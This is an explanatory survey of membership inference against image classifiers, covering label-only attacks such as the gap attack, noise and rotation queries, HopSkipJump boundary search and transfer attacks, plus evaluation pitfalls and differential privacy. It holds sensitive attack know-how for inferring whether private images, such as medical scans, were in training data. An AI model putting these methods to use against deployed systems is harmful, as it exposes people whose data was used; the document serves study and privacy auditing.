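# What a classifier's predicted labels reveal about its training data, and whether protecting the training images helps

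## Predicted labels, confidence scores and the ways training data can leak

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Its developer trains it on a large collection of labelled example images, using an algorithm that adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network, called weights, until the network picks the right class for most of the images. These images are often private, such as hospital scans or photographs of customers' faces, even when anyone may use the finished classifier. Someone who only sends in pictures and reads the answers may be able to tell whether a particular picture was in the training set, or to construct a picture that shows what the training images of some class looked like.

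The target model is the classifier whose training data might leak. Images in its training set are members, and all other images are non-members. Owners who worry about leaks often either make the target model return only the name of a class, or encrypt, encode or otherwise alter the images before training (image protection). Judging whether these precautions work requires knowing what information the attacker has.

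### From scores to a label

Take a classifier for photographs of skin with three classes: mole, melanoma and wart. For each photograph the last layer of the network computes one raw number per class, a logit. Suppose the logits are 4.0 for mole, 2.0 for melanoma and 1.0 for wart. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one,

$$\text{softmax}(v)_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}},$$

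which here come to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These are the confidence scores. The class with the highest score, mole, is the predicted label, also known as the hard label. The scores look like probabilities, but Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, decline to call them that, because nothing in the softmax guarantees that they behave as such.

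A second photograph, with logits of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.0, gets scores of roughly 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. Its label is also mole. Anyone who sees the scores can tell that melanoma was a close second, which the label alone doesn't reveal.

Some of this lost information may still be recoverable. Darkening the second photograph slightly may well flip its label to melanoma, while the first would probably need a much bigger change. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. An image's boundary distance is how far somebody must change it before it crosses that surface. Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out that in a linear model with two classes, this distance gives the same information as the score. This isn't exactly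 true of deep networks, but if distance and score are still roughly related in them, an attacker with enough labels for altered copies of an image can recover part of what a single label leaves out.

### Two kinds of leak

Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in a model's training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought the attack to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, and gave an example that later papers keep repeating. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, say to choose the right dose of a drug. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has the disease, even though the model only predicts doses.

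This differs from what any useful model reveals about people in general. If training uncovers a link between a visible trait and a disease, the link applies to everyone with the trait, including people whose data the hospital never had. No choice of training data could prevent this, so Shokri and colleagues count as a leak only what the model reveals about members beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

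How much harm membership inference does in practice is disputed. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that most training sets cover only part of a population, so an attacker cannot be sure that a matching record belongs to the person in question. If the set covers everybody, learning that someone is in it reveals nothing new. This argument is strong for tables, in which many people share an age, a sex and a postcode, but weaker for images, because two patients do not share a scan. Even in the textbook case, though, the attacker must already hold the scan, and somebody who holds a scan of a tumour has little need of a classifier to learn about the tumour. The danger is clearer when an innocuous image belongs to a sensitive dataset, such as an ordinary portrait in the files of an addiction clinic.

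Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe model inversion as an attempt to run the model backward. The attacker needs no candidate image, but picks a class and searches for an image that the model assigns to it, usually with a penalty for images that look unnatural. The result is not normally a copy of a training image. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, explain that inversion recovers aggregate details of a class rather than individual examples. For the class "wart", that means a generic wart, which harms nobody. In a face-recognition model, however, each class is one person, so an image of the class shows that person's face.

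### What the attacker holds

Under label-only access, the attacker can submit inputs and see only the predicted label for each, which is the least a usable classifier can return. Choquette-Choo and colleagues consider this realistic because many people meet a model only indirectly, through a larger system that acts on its predictions, such as one that opens a door or keeps it shut. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, likewise argue that real applications rarely expose scores. Some services also return an explanation with each prediction, for instance a measure of how much each part of the input mattered, so their models are not label-only. *XposedMIA* (2026) classes attacks on such explanations separately from label-only attacks, and also separates out label-only attacks that need few queries.

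Papers that attack "labels only" usually grant the attacker a good deal more than the labels, and a reader should check what.

An attacker needs the candidate image to run a membership test. Choquette-Choo and colleagues assume the attacker has found it. The image is easy to find if it is a photograph someone posted online, but hard to find if it is a medical scan.

The attacker may also know the candidate's true label. Anyone can label a photograph of a cat, but an attacker with a photograph of a lesion may not know what the biopsy found. Earlier work by Salem and colleagues suggests that attacks without the true label often perform as well as attacks with it.

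An attacker may also have similar data, meaning images from the same source as the training set but not in it. Its main use is to train shadow models, which are imitations of the target model and were invented by Shokri and colleagues. The attacker knows which images each shadow model was trained on, so they can learn how its responses to members and non-members differ, then apply the same rule to the target. It is reasonable to assume that an attacker has similar data when the-training images are everyday photographs, but less so when they are scans of a rare disease from one hospital. Jebreel and colleagues warn that attacks relying on similar data raise many false alarms when it differs from the real training set. Li and Zhang showed that an attack can work without similar data or a shadow model, as one of their two methods does.

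Knowing the target's architecture (the type and size of the network) seems to matter least. Developers often publish the architecture, and Li and Zhang's attack worked about as well when they gave their shadow models a wide range of other architectures.

The last item is a query budget, the number of inputs the attacker can submit. Jebreel and colleagues class up to 100 queries per candidate as low and more than 500 as high, partly because long runs of queries are easier to detect. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used about 2,500 queries per image in one of their attacks, which cost some 25 cents, and note that an attacker can get around query limits by opening many accounts. Money is therefore hardly an obstacle, though avoiding detection might be.

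### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers measure membership inference with a game. In Carlini and colleagues' version, a referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training image (a member) or a new image from the same source (a non-member). The attacker guesses which it received. Over many rounds, the true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it calls members.

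Most attacks give each image a membership score and count it as a member if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold identifies more members but also mistakes more non-members for members. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate (the share of members correctly identified) against the false-positive rate (the share of non-members mistaken for members) across all thresholds. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 50% means guessing and 100% means perfect separation. Many papers instead report balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the candidates are members. Others report the attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

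An average such as balanced accuracy can badly misrepresent how much an attack threatens privacy. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, although the first destroys some people's privacy and the second is useless. In practice, a simple attack on a model they trained reached 60% balanced accuracy but identified no members of the training set at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, and the field has largely adopted this measure.

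Even that figure has to be read alongside the share of members among the candidates. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the attacker tries it on 10,000 images. If 1,000 of them are members, the attack flags 50 members and about 9 non-members, so roughly 85% of the flagged images are members. If only 100 are members, it flags 5 members and about 10 non-members, so most of the flagged images are non-members. Jebreel and colleagues assume that one candidate in ten is a member and require 95% of the flagged images to be members. Choquette-Choo and colleagues defend the even split between members and non-members with the example of an attacker who may know that somebody took part in one of two medical studies, but not which one.

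The measured leakage also depends on who runs the attack. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an auditor, who knows which examples were in the training data and can pick the best threshold, from an attacker, who has to estimate the threshold from shadow models. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, the balanced accuracy of one well-known score-based attack fell from 74% for the auditor to 67% for the attacker, while another attack's accuracy did not fall. Anyone testing a claim that a model leaks nothing should take the auditor's position, because a real attacker's poor threshold is a matter of luck and doesn't show that the model protects its training data.

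### Why training leaves a trace

All of these tests depend on the target model responding differently to members. It does so because training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the model's scores on the training images are from the correct answers. The model improves on other images only to the extent that they resemble the training images. Large networks can drive the training error to zero, even on images with random labels, where there is no pattern to find. So a network can get a training image right either through features that the whole class shares or through peculiarities of that one image. Relying on those peculiarities is called memorisation. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on unseen data, and the difference in accuracy is called the train-test gap.

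Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes. One network classified 99.97% of its training images and 87.91% of unseen images correctly, and an attack on it had an AUC of 60%. A network with about fourteen times as many parameters had a wider gap between the two accuracies, about 16.5 percentage points, and the AUC rose to 64%. Chen and colleagues found that the leak grew during training. When they gave a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels, which a network can only memorise, the best attack's balanced accuracy rose from 82% to 87%.

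Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. The evidence that it isn't necessary is limited, because the proof relies on a training algorithm deliberately altered to plant membership information in the model. Khalil and colleagues offer evidence from ordinary training. They curbed overfitting until test accuracy reached almost 92%, and the attack's AUC was still 56%. The images that remained most exposed were mainly outliers in their class, such as a cat behind a red net. That model still had an eight-point gap between training and test accuracy, so some overfitting remained. But there is also a theoretical reason to expect some leakage without overfitting, because Feldman showed, in a result recounted in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), that when data contains many rare cases,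 a model may have to memorise some of them to come close to the best possible accuracy.

*Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (2026) tests whether the trace lies in an image's fine detail, which networks learn late in training. Removing that detail widened the average difference in confidence between members and non-members, but the spread within each group grew faster, so the two groups became harder to tell apart.

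Small training sets make leakage worse, which is why medical models recur in this literature. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that small hospital cohorts often lead to heavy memorisation. Published success rates need careful reading, because an attack that succeeds on a model with a large train-test gap may work much less well on one that generalises well. Jebreel and colleagues could establish this gap for 37 combinations of attack and dataset in well-known papers, and it exceeded ten points in 27 of them.

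The key finding for label-only access is Li and Zhang's: members lie farther from the decision boundary than non-members do. Overfitting therefore affects the labels in two ways. The classifier labels a higher share of members correctly, which an attacker can exploit with a single query per image, and its correct labels on members withstand larger changes to the image.

### Differential privacy

If the trouble is that one image can leave its mark on a model, an obvious remedy is to limit how large the mark can be. Differential privacy makes this precise. Let $A$ be a training algorithm with some randomness in it, and let $S$ and $S'$ be two training sets that differ in a single example. The algorithm satisfies $\epsilon$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $Y$ of possible resulting models,

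$$\Pr[A(S) \in Y] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in Y].$$

Swapping one example for another can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.1, so someone examining the model can hardly tell which of the two training sets produced it. With $\epsilon = 5$ it is about 148, so the guarantee is very weak. Practical private training methods, which add noise during training, usually satisfy a looser version that adds a small constant $\delta$ to the right-hand side.

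Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage of any membership attack on an $\epsilon$-differentially private model is at most $e^{\epsilon} - 1$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, the attack's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most about 10.5 percentage points. The bound holds whether the attacker reads labels, scores or weights, which distinguishes it from any measure that only trims the output. Above $\epsilon \approx 0.69$, however, the bound permits an advantage of 100%, so a developer who trains with a larger $\epsilon$ has to attack the model to find out how much it leaks.

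## Setting up a membership test and its one-query baseline

To measure how much a model leaks, a developer has to attack it. The attack needs a group of members, a group of non-members, a rule for telling them apart and a count of the rule's errors. Flaws in this design can make the model look more or less private than it is.

### Choosing the two groups

Members and non-members should come from the same source, and chance alone should decide which images go into training. Yeom and colleagues showed that if both groups are random draws from one distribution and a coin flip decides which group supplies the image to be tested, the image by itself carries no information about its group. The chance that it is a member is one half before anyone queries the model, so any success beyond one half must come from the model.

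Suppose instead that a clinic trained its skin classifier on photographs taken up to 2023, and the tester takes non-members from 2025, after the clinic bought a new camera. The classifier may do worse on the new photographs because their colours differ. A membership test would then separate the groups well, and the tester would report a leak that may not exist. A poor choice of non-members can also hide a real leak. If they are clean textbook pictures, the classifier may do as well on them as on its training images.

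A quick check is to train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart from the images alone. If it beats guessing on images it wasn't trained on, the groups differ and the tester needs better ones. Splitting by patient rather than by photograph also helps. Otherwise, two pictures of the same mole can end up in different groups, and the test records a false alarm when the attacker correctly infers that the patient was in the data.

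Researchers usually get matching groups by shuffling a public dataset and training on half of it. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, did this for most of their image classifiers and kept the other half as non-members. Jebreel and colleagues point out that a model trained on half the data tends to overfit more than the one its owner would deploy. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained some of their CIFAR-10 models on only 2,500 images, because they wanted to compare labels with scores in settings where score-based attacks were known to work. Their success rates therefore don't carry over to models trained on more data. The owner of a finished model can avoid this problem by using test images that they set aside at random before training.

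### Keeping the attacker's data apart

Attacks that use shadow models need an additional pool of images. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) splits each dataset into 15,000 members, 15,000 non-members and 30,000 images for the attacker. In *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) split each dataset into five parts that share no images. They use two to train and test the target model, two to train and test a shadow model, and the last to train the other local models that some attacks require.

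Choquette-Choo and colleagues also kept the pools separate, except on CIFAR-100. That dataset has only 60,000 images and they wanted to train the target model on 30,000 of them, so they used the target's members as the shadow model's non-members and vice versa. A real attacker who had the images sorted this way would already know which ones the target was trained on. The overlap probably had little effect on their boundary-distance attack, which uses the shadow model only to set a single threshold. An attack that trains a neural network on the shadow model's answers could more easily learn facts about individual images.

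### Fixing the threshold

Choosing the threshold that best separates the target's own members from its non-members requires the membership labels that the attack is supposed to infer. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) measured how this choice affects a strong score-based attack. They trained 256 models on CIFAR-10 with extra measures against overfitting, used each model as the target once, and aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%.

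With the threshold set on the target's own images, no non-member crossed it and every accusation was right. This was guaranteed because the intended false-positive rate was 0.001%, which is less than one image out of at most 30,000 non-members, so the threshold had to be above the highest-scoring non-member. When the researchers instead used the median threshold from the other 255 models, the false-positive rate averaged 0.033%, about thirty times the intended rate, and varied greatly from model to model. On average, about 91% of the accusations were then right if one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% if one in a hundred was.

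An auditor who knows the true members can still use that knowledge by splitting the known members and non-members into two halves, setting the threshold on one half and counting mistakes on the other. The auditor can also avoid choosing a threshold by publishing the whole ROC curve, although its far left end depends on a handful of images.

An attacker without such knowledge can hold back some images for calibration. In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) train imitations of the target on one part of the attacker's data and keep some non-members out of all training. They then compare each candidate's score with the scores of these non-members. If only 1% of them look at least as member-like as the candidate, a non-member would look that member-like about 1% of the time. They also correct for testing many candidates at once, aiming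 to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accusations that are wrong. But the calibration scores come from the imitations, so the method depends on non-members scoring much the same on the target. The results of Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they will.

### Reporting the result

A report should state the target's training and test accuracy, the size of each group, the number of members found and the number of false alarms. The number of non-members limits how low a false-positive rate the test can measure. With 10,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% means ten images. With 500, a test that raises no false alarms could still have an underlying false-positive rate of about 0.6%, and some medical projects cannot spare even 500 images.

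The report should also say how much the result varies when the tester repeats the whole procedure. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found that the set of images flagged at extremely low false-positive rates changed a lot between runs, though the ranking of images by score was steadier. One run is therefore weak evidence about which people are exposed.

### The gap attack

The simplest membership test needs one query and the candidate image's true label. The attacker submits the image and calls it a member if the predicted label is correct. Choquette-Choo and colleagues named this the gap attack, and the idea goes back to Yeom and colleagues.

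Its error rates follow directly from the target's accuracy. The attack finds a member whenever the model classifies that member correctly, so its true-positive rate is the training accuracy, $a_{\text{train}}$. It wrongly accuses a non-member whenever the model classifies that non-member correctly, so its false-positive rate is the test accuracy, $a_{\text{test}}$. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members found and the share of non-members cleared:

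$$\frac{a_{\text{train}} + (1 - a_{\text{test}})}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

The attacker's advantage then equals the train-test gap. Yeom and colleagues proved a more general version for any loss with a maximum $B$. An attacker who says "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by $B$ has an advantage equal to the average loss on unseen images minus the average loss on training images, divided by $B$. If the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, this method is the gap attack.

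The attack requires no shadow model and no threshold, so anyone can run it on any classifier that returns its real labels. On the models that Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained, its balanced accuracy was 83.5% for CIFAR-100 and 53.2% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The CIFAR-100 figure means only that the model was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on others. A more elaborate attack that reached 85% on the same model would have improved on this baseline by only 1.5 percentage points.

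*Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) uses this to criticize much of the label-only literature. The usual test sets include images that the target misclassifies, most of which are non-members, so an attack can get most of these right just by labeling every misclassified image a non-member. The paper proposes testing only on correctly classified images, half of them members. The gap attack scores exactly 50% on such a set, and most earlier label-only attacks also failed to distinguish members from non-members. Attacks that do better, described in the next two sections, need more queries or better-chosen ones.

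### From balanced accuracy to accusations

One of the networks that Li and colleagues attacked, a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, had a training accuracy of 1.000 and a test accuracy of 0.756. The gap attack's balanced accuracy on it is therefore 0.5 + 0.244/2, or 62.2%. The attack correctly identifies every member, but it also labels 75.6% of non-members as members.

How many of its accusations are right depends on the base rate $p$, the share of members among the candidates:

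$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Take 10,000 candidates, of whom 1% are members. The attack names all 100 members along with about 7,484 of the 9,900 non-members, so about 1.3% of its accusations are right. Picking candidates at random would give 1%. If 10% of the candidates are members the figure is 12.8%, and even at the 50% that most papers assume it is only 56.9%.

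The formula also gives the highest false-positive rate an attacker can tolerate. If 1% of candidates are members and the attacker wants 95% of accusations to be right, an attack that finds every member can have a false-positive rate of at most 0.053%. If the attack finds only one member in twenty, the limit falls to about 0.003%.

The gap attack is much more reliable when it labels an image a non-member. It does so about 2,416 times in this example and is right every time, because the network misclassified none of its training images. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to identifying members and non-members, so it cannot show that the attack is certain only about non-members, where a correct guess does no harm.

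Carlini and colleagues found the same lopsidedness in 2021 in the attack that calls an image a member if its loss is low. The attack was right about all of the 1% of images with the highest loss, which it called non-members, but only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss, which it called members. It did no better than guessing at any false-positive rate below 20%. The AUC doesn't solve the problem, because it averages over all false-positive rates, including those above 50%, where no attacker would want to operate.

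Results like these led them to recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. They preferred this to precision because precision depends on the base rate, which is often unknown, while the true-positive and false-positive rates do not. Readers can still calculate precision by putting their own base rate into the formula.

The gap attack does very badly by this measure. It gives only two answers, so the attacker has no threshold to raise and can reduce false alarms only by picking a few of the correctly classified images at random and calling those members. On the VGG-16, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means picking one in 756 of them, which finds 0.13% of the members. A label-only attack on that network has to find clearly more than this for its extra queries to be useful.

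### How realistic the published tests are

In a 2026 critical review, Jebreel and colleagues applied this kind of scrutiny to 13 influential attacks, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They checked whether the target model was overfitted and whether anyone would deploy it, which they took to mean a test accuracy within 5% of the best published. Only 12 of the 50 combinations with enough information met this accuracy standard. Of the 37 for which they could assess overfitting, seven had a target that met the standard and was not overfitted. In 16 of the 61 combinations, precision reached the required 95% when one candidate in ten was a member. Eight of the 13 attacks were computationally demanding by the review's standard, mostly because they require several extra models. No attack met all the conditions at once, and Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak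 threat under realistic conditions.

The review is convincing about the tests but less so about the threat. The best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, so a network with 92.4% fails the deployment condition. But a hospital with a few hundred scans of a rare disease may well deploy an overfitted model that is far from the best possible, because it has nothing better. The cost condition makes sense for a casual attacker, but an owner who wants an upper limit on the leak has no reason to leave out an expensive attack. The precision condition, though, is sometimes too lenient. The review counts as reliable an attack that found about three CIFAR-10 members with no false alarms, while noting how few that is. In a single run with equal numbers of members and non-members, three images picked at random would all be members one time in eight.

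All 13 attacks use scores or losses, so the review doesn't test how attacks that see only labels would fare under the same conditions.

Its test for overfitting, a train-test gap of more than ten percentage points, can also miss a leak. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models that averaged 99.94% accuracy on training images and 93.63% on others. The gap attack would reach a balanced accuracy of 53.2% on such a model. But the average loss was 71 times higher on unseen images than on training images, and the score-based attack found about 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A small accuracy gap therefore shows that a single label per image reveals little, but not that the model is safe.

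## Measuring how much an image must change before its label does

The gap attack cannot distinguish between two images that the model classifies correctly, because it uses only one label per image. In 2020, two groups, Choquette-Choo and colleagues and Li and Zhang, addressed this by also submitting altered copies of the candidate image to the model. They inferred that the image was in the training data if its label was hard to change.

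### Why distance can stand in for confidence

The reasoning is exact for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the sum into a confidence score for the first class:

$$h(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A score above one half means the first class, so the decision boundary consists of all images with $w \cdot x + b = 0$. This boundary is flat, and the vector $w$ stands at right angles to it. The shortest way from an image to the boundary therefore runs along $w$. Each unit of distance in that direction lowers the sum by $\lVert w \rVert$, the length of $w$, so the sum reaches zero after a distance of

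$$d(x) = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert} = \frac{1}{\lVert w \rVert}\,\ln\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}.$$

The right-hand side rises whenever the score rises. If $\lVert w \rVert = 2$, an image with a score of 0.6 is 0.20 from the boundary, one with 0.9 is 1.10 away, and one with 0.99 is 2.30 away. An attacker who can measure these distances from labels alone can therefore rank the images in the same order as someone who sees the scores.

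A deep network has no single $w$, but close to a given image it behaves roughly like a linear model. The distance to the decision boundary is then roughly the top class's lead over the runner-up divided by how steeply that lead falls as the image changes. This steepness is the same everywhere in logistic regression but varies in a deep network, so two images with identical scores can lie at different distances. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues extend the link between scores and distance to deep networks, they call it a thesis and support it with earlier work suggesting that networks are close to linear near the data.

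The attacker also has to assume that training pushes the boundary away from members, and doesn't just raise the scores at those points. Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, give a reason to doubt this. They conjecture that a trained classifier has narrow peaks of confidence around its training examples. In an experiment with artificial data in four classes, they shifted points towards the centre of a neighbouring class, and the scores of training points changed after smaller shifts than the scores of new points. A narrow peak raises the score without moving the boundary much, so an attacker who measures only distance would miss it. Their attack adds up the changes in the score along the path to the boundary, so it needs more than labels.

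### Adding random noise

The simplest way to estimate the distance $d$ is to add noise. The attacker makes copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel, submits the copies and counts how many still get the true label. In a linear model, only the part of the noise that points along $w$ can change the label. That part is also Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, so the expected share of copies that keep their label is $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. This share is about 84% when $d = s$ and about 98% when $d = 2s$.

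The attacker uses a shadow model to choose how much noise to add, since every copy keeps its label if there is too little noise and hardly any does if there is too much. The attacker also uses it to choose what share of copies must keep their label for an image to count as a member. This requires the true label and data similar to the target's training data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also gave the attacker the target's architecture and training method, and found that one shadow model worked about as well as several.

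The estimate is crude because, with 100 copies and a true share of 84%, chance alone typically moves the count by about four copies. Still, adding noise did better than the other label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget below about 300 queries per image. Choquette-Choo and colleagues could beat the gap attack by four percentage points of balanced accuracy even with fewer than 100 queries. An attacker who expects the service to notice long runs of queries would do best to start with noise.

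### Rotating and shifting the image

Rotations and shifts need even fewer queries. For rotations, the attacker submits the original image and two copies, one rotated $r$ degrees left and the other $r$ degrees right. For shifts, the attacker picks a number of pixels $d$ and submits the original and every copy whose horizontal and vertical displacements add up to $d$, which makes $4d+1$ queries. A one-pixel shift takes five queries, and a two-pixel shift takes nine.

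The attacker records whether the classifier labels each copy correctly and feeds this list into a small neural network with two layers of ten neurons. The network has learned from a shadow model which patterns of right and wrong labels are typical of members, so the attacker doesn't have to set a distance threshold. This attack requires the same knowledge as the noise attack.

On CIFAR-10, this attack beat the gap attack for rotations of 1 to 8 degrees and shifts of one or two pixels, by three to four percentage points at best. Smaller changes rarely altered any label, while larger ones caused mistakes on both members and non-members.

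The method is especially useful when the developer trained the target on rotated or shifted copies of each image, a common practice called data augmentation. The network may then have memorised the copies as well as the originals, and the attacker's queries can match images used in training. The attack works best if the attacker shifts images by the same number of pixels as the developer did. Choquette-Choo and colleagues think this number is easy to guess, because developers tend to use the same settings for a given kind of image.

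### Searching for the boundary

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers had already built algorithms that search for the smallest such alteration using only the classifier's predicted labels. Both groups turned one of these, HopSkipJump, from *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), into a membership test.

1. The attacker blends the image with more and more random noise until the label changes.
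2. The attacker draws a line from this mislabelled image back to the original and asks for the label at the midpoint. One half of the line still has different labels at its two ends, so the attacker halves that part again, and so on until the point is almost on the boundary.
3. From this boundary point $x_t$ the attacker takes $B$ tiny steps of length $\delta$ in random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$. A step counts as $\phi = +1$ if the label there is wrong and as $\phi = -1$ if it is the original label. The average
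$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$
points roughly at right angles to the boundary, away from the region with the original label.
4. The attacker moves in that direction, halving the step if necessary until the new point is mislabelled, and returns to the second step. The line back to the original now usually crosses the boundary at a closer point.

The third step uses most of the queries. With the standard settings, it takes $100\sqrt{t}$ queries in round $t$, or about 2,250 over ten rounds. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, each search along the line adds about 18 more. A budget of 2,500 queries therefore allows only about ten rounds.

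That is too few queries to find the true distance. On one CIFAR-10 network, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured a median distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a distance of 0.56 means changing each pixel by less than 3 of its 255 brightness levels on average.) A membership test can still work with inexact estimates, as long as they are larger for members than for non-members.

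Choquette-Choo and colleagues give misclassified images a distance of zero and call an image a member if its distance exceeds a single threshold, which they tune on a shadow model. With about 2,500 queries per image on CIFAR-10, the attack did as well as a reference attack that measured distances with full access to the network's weights. Boundary search is therefore the natural choice for an auditor, who has no reason to save queries. It assumes that the model always returns the same label for the same image. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the algorithm to classifiers whose labels are partly random.

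Their strongest attack combines two of these methods. It measures the boundary distance of the image and of its shifted copies, and a neural network uses these distances to predict whether the image was in the training data. On CIFAR-10, this took about 12,500 queries per image, as many as five boundary searches, which would cost about $1.25 at the rate Choquette-Choo and colleagues quote. The balanced accuracies below come from a CIFAR-100 model with 30,000 training images and an MNIST model with 1,000.

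| Label-only attack | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | 83.5% | 53.2% |
| Rotations or shifts | 84.6% | 53.9% |
| Boundary distance | 88.0% | 57.8% |
| Boundary distance of shifted copies | 89.2% | 58.7% |

On CIFAR-100, thousands of queries beyond the first add 4.5 percentage points, and five times as many add another 1.2.

### Boundary search without similar data

Li and Zhang run the same search for an attacker who has no similar data and no shadow model. They allow HopSkipJump 15,000 queries per image. They also try the algorithm from *QEBA* (2020) with 7,000 queries per image. It saves queries by trying only directions from a small, well-chosen set.

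An attacker without a shadow model needs another way to set the threshold. Li and Zhang generate 100 images of random pixels, which cannot be members, and measure how far each lies from the boundary. The attacker then uses a percentile of these distances as the threshold. Any choice between the 30th and 80th percentile gave similar results on the most overfitted model for each dataset.

Using images of random pixels to set the threshold gives an attacker a workable cutoff, but it doesn't control the number of false alarms. There is no reason why random pixels should lie as far from the boundary as real photographs that the model never trained on. Li and Zhang judged the thresholds by the F1 score, which combines the share of members found with the share of images called members that really are. When half the candidates are members, calling every image a member already scores 0.67. In this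 test, the three datasets other than CIFAR-100 had only 100 training images each, which made members and non-members unusually easy to separate.

Three of the four ways Li and Zhang measured the change worked about equally well. On a CIFAR-10 model trained on 2,000 images, the AUC was about 90% with the straight-line distance, the sum of all pixel changes or the largest single change. It was only 74% with the number of changed pixels, probably because the search changes nearly every pixel a little.

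Li and Zhang also examined how the AUC grows with the number of queries. It levelled off after about 2,500, in line with the other group's result. On a CIFAR-10 model it had already reached 82.3% after 131 queries, and they conclude that limiting queries is unlikely to be a suitable defence. But the gap attack reached 81.5% on the same model with one query, so the other 130 added only 0.8 percentage points. This example shows that a query limit cannot stop the gap attack, but not that a limit is useless against boundary search.

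### How far members lie from the boundary

The same CIFAR-10 model produced the most striking distances in the paper. On average, the search had to move members by 1.0755 before their label changed, and non-members by only 0.1102. That is almost a tenfold difference, but the model had just 100 training images. The gap attack's AUC of 81.5% implies a train-test accuracy gap of 63 percentage points, so the model misclassified at least 63% of the non-members. If the non-member average includes these images at distance zero, the correctly classified non-members must have averaged about 0.3 or more. The members' average was then less than four times as large.

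Li and Zhang checked the pattern with a second measure, the certified radius. It is defined for a smoothed classifier, which returns the label the model gives most often to noisy copies of an image. The certified radius is a distance within which a theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier's label will not change. The average radius was larger for members than for non-members in 23 of the 24 models they tested, six for each of four datasets. The differences were often small, though. For a CIFAR-10 model trained on 3,000 images, the averages were 0.139 for members and 0.120 for non-members, and for one trained on 500 they were practically equal.

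These results support the claim that training images lie farther from the decision boundary, on average, than other images do. The evidence is weaker for models trained on tens of thousands of images, because Li and Zhang did not test such models.

### Copying the target and attacking the copy

Li and Zhang's other method, the transfer attack, uses a shadow model instead of measuring distances. The attacker submits a collection of similar images to the target and records the predicted labels, then trains the shadow model on these images with the predicted labels in place of the true ones. They run the candidate image through the shadow model, compute the loss from the shadow model's confidence scores and the image's true label, and call the image a member if the loss is low. To set the threshold, they can hold back some of the similar images as known non-members and measure their losses.

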